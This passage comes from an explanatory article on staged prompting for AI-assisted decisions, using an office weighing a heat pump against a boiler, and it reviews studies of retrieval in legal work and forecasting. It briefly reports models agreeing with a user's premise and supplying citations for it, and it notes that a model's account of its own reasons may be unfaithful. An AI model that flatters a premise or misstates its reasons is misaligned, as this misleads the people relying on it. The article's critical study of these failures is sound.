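| Carbon dioxide per year | 12 tonnes | 2.6 tonnes |

Over the eight years left on the office's lease, the heat pump would cost £30,400 more than a new boiler and avoid about 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out at roughly £400 for each tonne avoided. A search could find the prices and the emissions, but not whether the office is willing to pay £400 a tonne.

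An example of a direct request is "Should our office replace its gas boiler with a heat pump?" A model that answers immediately has to guess the goal, the budget and the length of the lease. It might say yes and then list advantages that are true of heat pumps in general but don't matter to this office.

A staged request splits the decision into five prompts. Most of the steps have some experimental support, but the sequence as a whole is based on judgement.

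### Start with the goal and the constraints

> We rent a 600-square-metre office with an old gas boiler. We want to cut our emissions, and we can spend up to £50,000 now. The lease has eight years left. The heating can't be off for more than a weekend in winter. We could buy a new gas boiler, buy a heat pump, or repair the old boiler. Restate our goal and constraints, and list anything else you need to know. Don't recommend anything yet.

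The car wash experiments support this step, since Claude usually answered correctly when instructed to write down the goal first. The request for missing information is based on judgement. A good reply would probably ask whether the landlord has to approve the work, which could rule out a heat pump whatever it costs.

Background also affects what a search tool looks for. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to judge online information, gives an example in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*. A social media post had blamed Bowlero, a chain of bowling alleys, for the decline of bowling leagues, and linked this to *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book about the decline of community life. When Caulfield asked Google's AI Mode for evidence about Bowlero without giving it any background, the answer seemed meant for someone deciding whether to go bowling that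 night. When he entered the text of the post first, he got an answer about leagues and corporate ownership.

### Collect facts without naming a favourite

> Search for the facts we need to compare these three options. Open every page you rely on. For each fact, copy a short exact quotation and give the publisher, the date and the type of building it describes. If you can't find something, write "not found". Don't say which option is best.

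The request shouldn't reveal which option the office prefers. Xiao and Yu found that a wrong suggestion from the user can bias both the search and the answer. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the writer Ben Stolovitz describes the same problem in literature searches, where ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it — and brings citations".

Postponing the recommendation also keeps a wrong early answer out of the context, where it could persist despite later evidence against it. This only reduces the risk, because the model may still lean towards one option without naming it, as the probe experiments showed.

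The request for quotations follows current advice from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. *Reduce hallucinations* tells developers to have Claude extract word-for-word quotations before it does a task involving documents of more than 20,000 tokens. In the example prompt, Claude reviews a privacy policy by making a numbered list of relevant passages and basing its analysis only on them. If it finds none, it has to say so. Anthropic's *Cite your sources* gives a similar prompt for questions about a company's financial report, but recommends using the citation feature built into Anthropic's programming interface instead.

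Anthropic doesn't report how much quoting first improves the answers. The advice makes sense, because a reader can quickly expose an invented quotation by searching the page for the exact words. But a genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, "Cuts heating bills by 40%" might come from a page about houses that previously used electric heaters, which is why the prompt also includes a request for the type of building.

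Extracting facts may not help by itself. In the PAVE study, a version that listed weighted facts before answering did worse than ordinary retrieval.

*Reduce hallucinations* also recommends telling Claude it may say that it doesn't know, and having it find a supporting quotation for each claim in its draft and remove any claim that lacks one. That can improve a press release, which is Anthropic's example, but with a recommendation, Claude could remove a false reason and still leave the recommendation in place.

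### List the evidence for and against each option

> For each option, list the best evidence for it and against it, using the quotations you collected. Mark any evidence from a company that sells the option. Find out how often similar projects have delivered what they promised. Then list the important things we still don't know. Don't add weak points just to make the lists equal.

This step borrows from what Caulfield calls "sorting prompts", which ask a model to organise the evidence without suggesting what it should conclude. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes them in a 2025 post and relays three versions:

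- "Facts and misconceptions and hype about what I posted"
- A request for the evidence on both sides of the claim
- A request for the most recent information, how it changes the analysis, if at all, and a link to it.

In one example, AI Mode usually recognised a false claim about a photograph of Shirley Slade, an American wartime pilot, but occasionally repeated it. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real. The reply first described the evidence on both sides as compelling, then worked through it and concluded that the photo was fake. Willison points out that the earlier wrong answers accurately summarised false information online, so they weren't inventions.

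Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests of follow-up prompts, graded them with an automatic scorer, and reports that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, even "What should a person know about this issue?" But Caulfield gives no scores, built the scorer, and worked with Google on teaching materials for AI Mode, so it would be good to see someone else run the same test.

The tests were also limited to claims, whereas the office wants a recommendation. Caulfield expects sorting prompts to work just as well on open-ended questions but says they are harder to test there, because there is no agreement on what evidence a good answer should include. Using the prompts on the boiler question is therefore an extrapolation.

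Sorting prompts normally follow a first answer, so they are also useful to someone who has already asked directly. The blog kau.sh adapts the wording to "What is the evidence for and against the claim/guidance just stated?" For the office, that is better than "Are you sure?", which isn't a request for new evidence. But the first recommendation is still in the context, so for an expensive decision it is safer to start a new conversation and go through the stages from the beginning.

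The request to mark sellers' evidence is based on Luo and Chen's experiments with promotional pages. The question about similar projects comes from research on forecasting, where retrieved articles made some models too optimistic. The instruction about weak points is a matter of judgement. Without it, a model asked for arguments on both sides might invent some for the side that has few.

### Ask what would reverse the recommendation

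> Recommend one option for the goal and constraints we gave you. Name the facts that matter most to the choice. For each one, say what would have to change for you to recommend something else. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, say so.

Suppose the model recommends the heat pump and says it would change its mind if the heat pump turned out to be less efficient than expected. The office can check this with some arithmetic. A heat pump is cheaper to run than the boiler when

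heat delivered per unit of electricity > boiler efficiency × (electricity price / gas price)

With the illustrative figures, the right-hand side is 0.85 × (25 / 7), or about 3.04. A heat pump that delivered 3.5 units of heat would save about £560 a year, and one that delivered 2.5 would cost £900 a year more. But even the more efficient one would save only about £4,500 over the lease, far less than the extra £30,000 it costs to buy. Efficiency is relevant, but on cost alone it wouldn't decide between the two, whereas a large grant or a contribution from the landlord might.

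This step rests mostly on judgement. The model also generates its account of what would change its answer, so that account can be as unfaithful as any other reason it gives. The office can test the account as the gardener could, by changing one figure in the evidence and asking again in a new conversation. If the account described a grant as decisive but the model gives the same answer without one, the grant probably wasn't decisive. Answers vary between runs, so the test is worth repeating a few times.

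### Check the decisive facts in a new session

> What grants can an office in England currently get for replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump? Give the amount, the conditions and the closing date, and link to the official page.

This prompt doesn't mention the recommendation, so the model has no recommendation to justify. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims about primes when asked about them in a new session. But a new session can't supply a fact the model never learned, as Tran's experiment showed, so the prompt includes a request to search. Someone in the office should then read the official page, because a second search may find the same misleading article as the first.

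Lawyers have got into trouble for skipping that last check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI made up. Most involve people representing themselves. Looking up a cited case in the court's own records would show whether it exists, but finding out whether it supports the argument takes more reading.

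### Does retrieval improve legal work?

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of retrieval and reasoning models in legal work. Law students completed assignments with Vincent AI (a 2024 tool that retrieves legal sources), o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) or no AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives detailed figures from an earlier version of the study, which had 127 students and six assignments.

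Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Only o1-preview deepened the legal analysis, in three assignments. Neither tool improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence that either made the work more accurate was mixed. The work contained three hallucinations in total with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview.

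This fits the idea that retrieval helps with facts more than with weighing them. But the tools used different models and prompts, so we can't attribute the differences to retrieval alone. With counts of only 3 and 11, chance could also explain much of the gap.

A specialised database may not improve accuracy much over ordinary web search. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products with ChatGPT with web search on 200 questions about American law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. On the questions they answered, the legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. The legal tools scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources.

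Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products. But the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, which Vals AI attributes to their grasp of context and their judgement. The three legal products scored lower when a question involved the laws of more than one place, but ChatGPT didn't. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI, so the results may overstate how well the products perform.

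Earlier legal tools made many mistakes despite having access to real cases. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested three of them in spring 2024 on about 200 questions. Two gave false or misleading information in more than one in six answers, and Westlaw's tool did so in a third. The Westlaw tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, though the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge, which may have made it look worse. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes a change in the usual error, from inventing cases without retrieval to misusing real ones or citing outdated law with it.

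Newer models haven't solved the problem. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four models with two search methods and asked them 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Of the two search methods, BM25 matches words and E5 matches meaning. The table shows how many answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

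| Model | Data protection, BM25 | Data protection, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

Neither search method was better for every model. GPT-5 made fewer errors with BM25 and GPT-4 made fewer with E5, so a system's reliability can't be judged from its model alone. Error rates also depend on the length of the answer, because an answer with 18 claims has more chances to include a bad one than an answer with seven.

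Das and colleagues give a stricter set of rates that count only contradicted claims, but for some systems these are higher than the rates in the table. That shouldn't be possible, since the table counts contradicted claims too, so the stricter rates are best ignored. In a separate set of questions written by people, those with a false premise led to many errors, which is another reason to check the assumptions in a request. The study didn't test the models without retrieval, so it can't show how much retrieval helped.

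### Does retrieval improve forecasts?

Whether a heat pump will save money depends partly on future energy prices, so the office also needs a forecast. Researchers can measure forecasts more objectively than legal advice by waiting to see what happens. They often use the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question it is

(probability given to "yes" − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

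Three studies from 2026 had models forecast past events with and without retrieval, limiting the search to material from before the outcome. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues used news articles to forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues used Reddit posts to forecast the answers to 216 Polymarket questions. *The Corroboration Illusion* tested small models on 500 questions. The table gives Brier scores for some of the models.

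| Study | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecast-Dojo* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| *Hindcast* | Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| *Hindcast* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| *The Corroboration Illusion* | Qwen, ordinary prompt | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| *The Corroboration Illusion* | Hermes | 0.192 | 0.226 |

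The scores are comparable only within a row. *Forecast-Dojo*, for instance, includes questions with many possible outcomes and adds up the errors for each outcome, which makes its scores higher.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, research tools improved the scores of all 12 models. GPT-5.5 picked the right outcome 57.7% of the time with them and 43.9% without them. The market did better, at 64.5%, possibly because traders had information that wasn't in the news archive. The tools included one for running calculations, so retrieval may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers had also chosen events that the archive covered well.

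Forecasts improved most when a lot of new evidence had appeared since the previous one. Across the 12 models, the improvement from the first forecast to the last correlated more strongly with how much new evidence a model wrote down (0.74) than with how many searches it ran (0.31). This somewhat supports asking for dated facts, although a correlation across 12 models doesn't show that writing them down caused the improvement.

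Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models in *Hindcast*. It helped most with sport and awards but did harm on some topics, most of all entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a song would reach number one that week. Most songs don't, so a model without retrieval usually got these right by saying no. With retrieval, models found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence for yes. Across the eight models with full records, retrieval turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Part of the gain in Brier score came from models giving less extreme probabilities when they were wrong.

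*The Corroboration Illusion* found a similar bias towards yes. The average forecast rose from 20% with no retrieved documents to 46% with three to five, although only about 15% of the events happened. Retrieval made the models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they overestimated the chances so much that their Brier scores got worse. A prompt designed to improve calibration halved the bias, but every model tested still did worse than if it had given every event a 15% chance.

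The office could run into the same problem. Most articles about heat pumps in offices describe installations that somebody finished and wanted to publicise. A model given five of them may overestimate the chance that a sixth installation will go well, so the third prompt includes a question about how often similar projects achieved the promised results.

Search may also fail to help. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had models predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the tests. Searching research papers reduced GPT-5's error from 14.7 to 14.0 but raised Qwen3-32B's from 19.6 to 20.8. The papers they found were usually only moderately relevant, and Qwen seldom searched.

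### When is a direct question good enough?

Searching uses far more text than ordinary chat. According to Willison, Anthropic reported in 2025 that agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and systems with several agents about 15 times as many. In *Forecast-Dojo*, a forecast by GPT-5.5 with research tools cost $5.85 on average. Letting the model keep notes from its earlier forecasts reduced this to $3.90, with no clear effect on quality.

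The office will probably spend more on reading the answers than on the model. Magesh and colleagues note that longer answers take much more time to check, because someone has to verify every claim and citation. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, one of the other tools. A staged request produces several such answers, but it can still be faster than doing the research by hand. The law students finished five of their six assignments 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI.

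The extra work is worthwhile if

cost of the extra work < reduction in the chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake

Suppose the staged request takes an extra two hours of staff time, costing £60, and the wrong heating system would waste £30,000. The request then saves money on average if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the office were choosing a £25 desk fan, the extra staff time would cost more than the office could lose by buying the wrong one.

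A direct question is also good enough when the answer is widely known or easy to check. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that models seldom need to search for well-known facts. Caulfield stops after the first answer when a short one will do, but goes further for anything that has high stakes, provokes strong emotion or will be shared.

The office can ask directly what a heat pump is, or how to keep the old boiler running through the winter, and use the five prompts only for the purchase. If time is short, it could combine the first four into one message that asks for the goal, the quotations, the evidence and the recommendation in that order. But then nobody could correct a misunderstood goal before the model starts searching.
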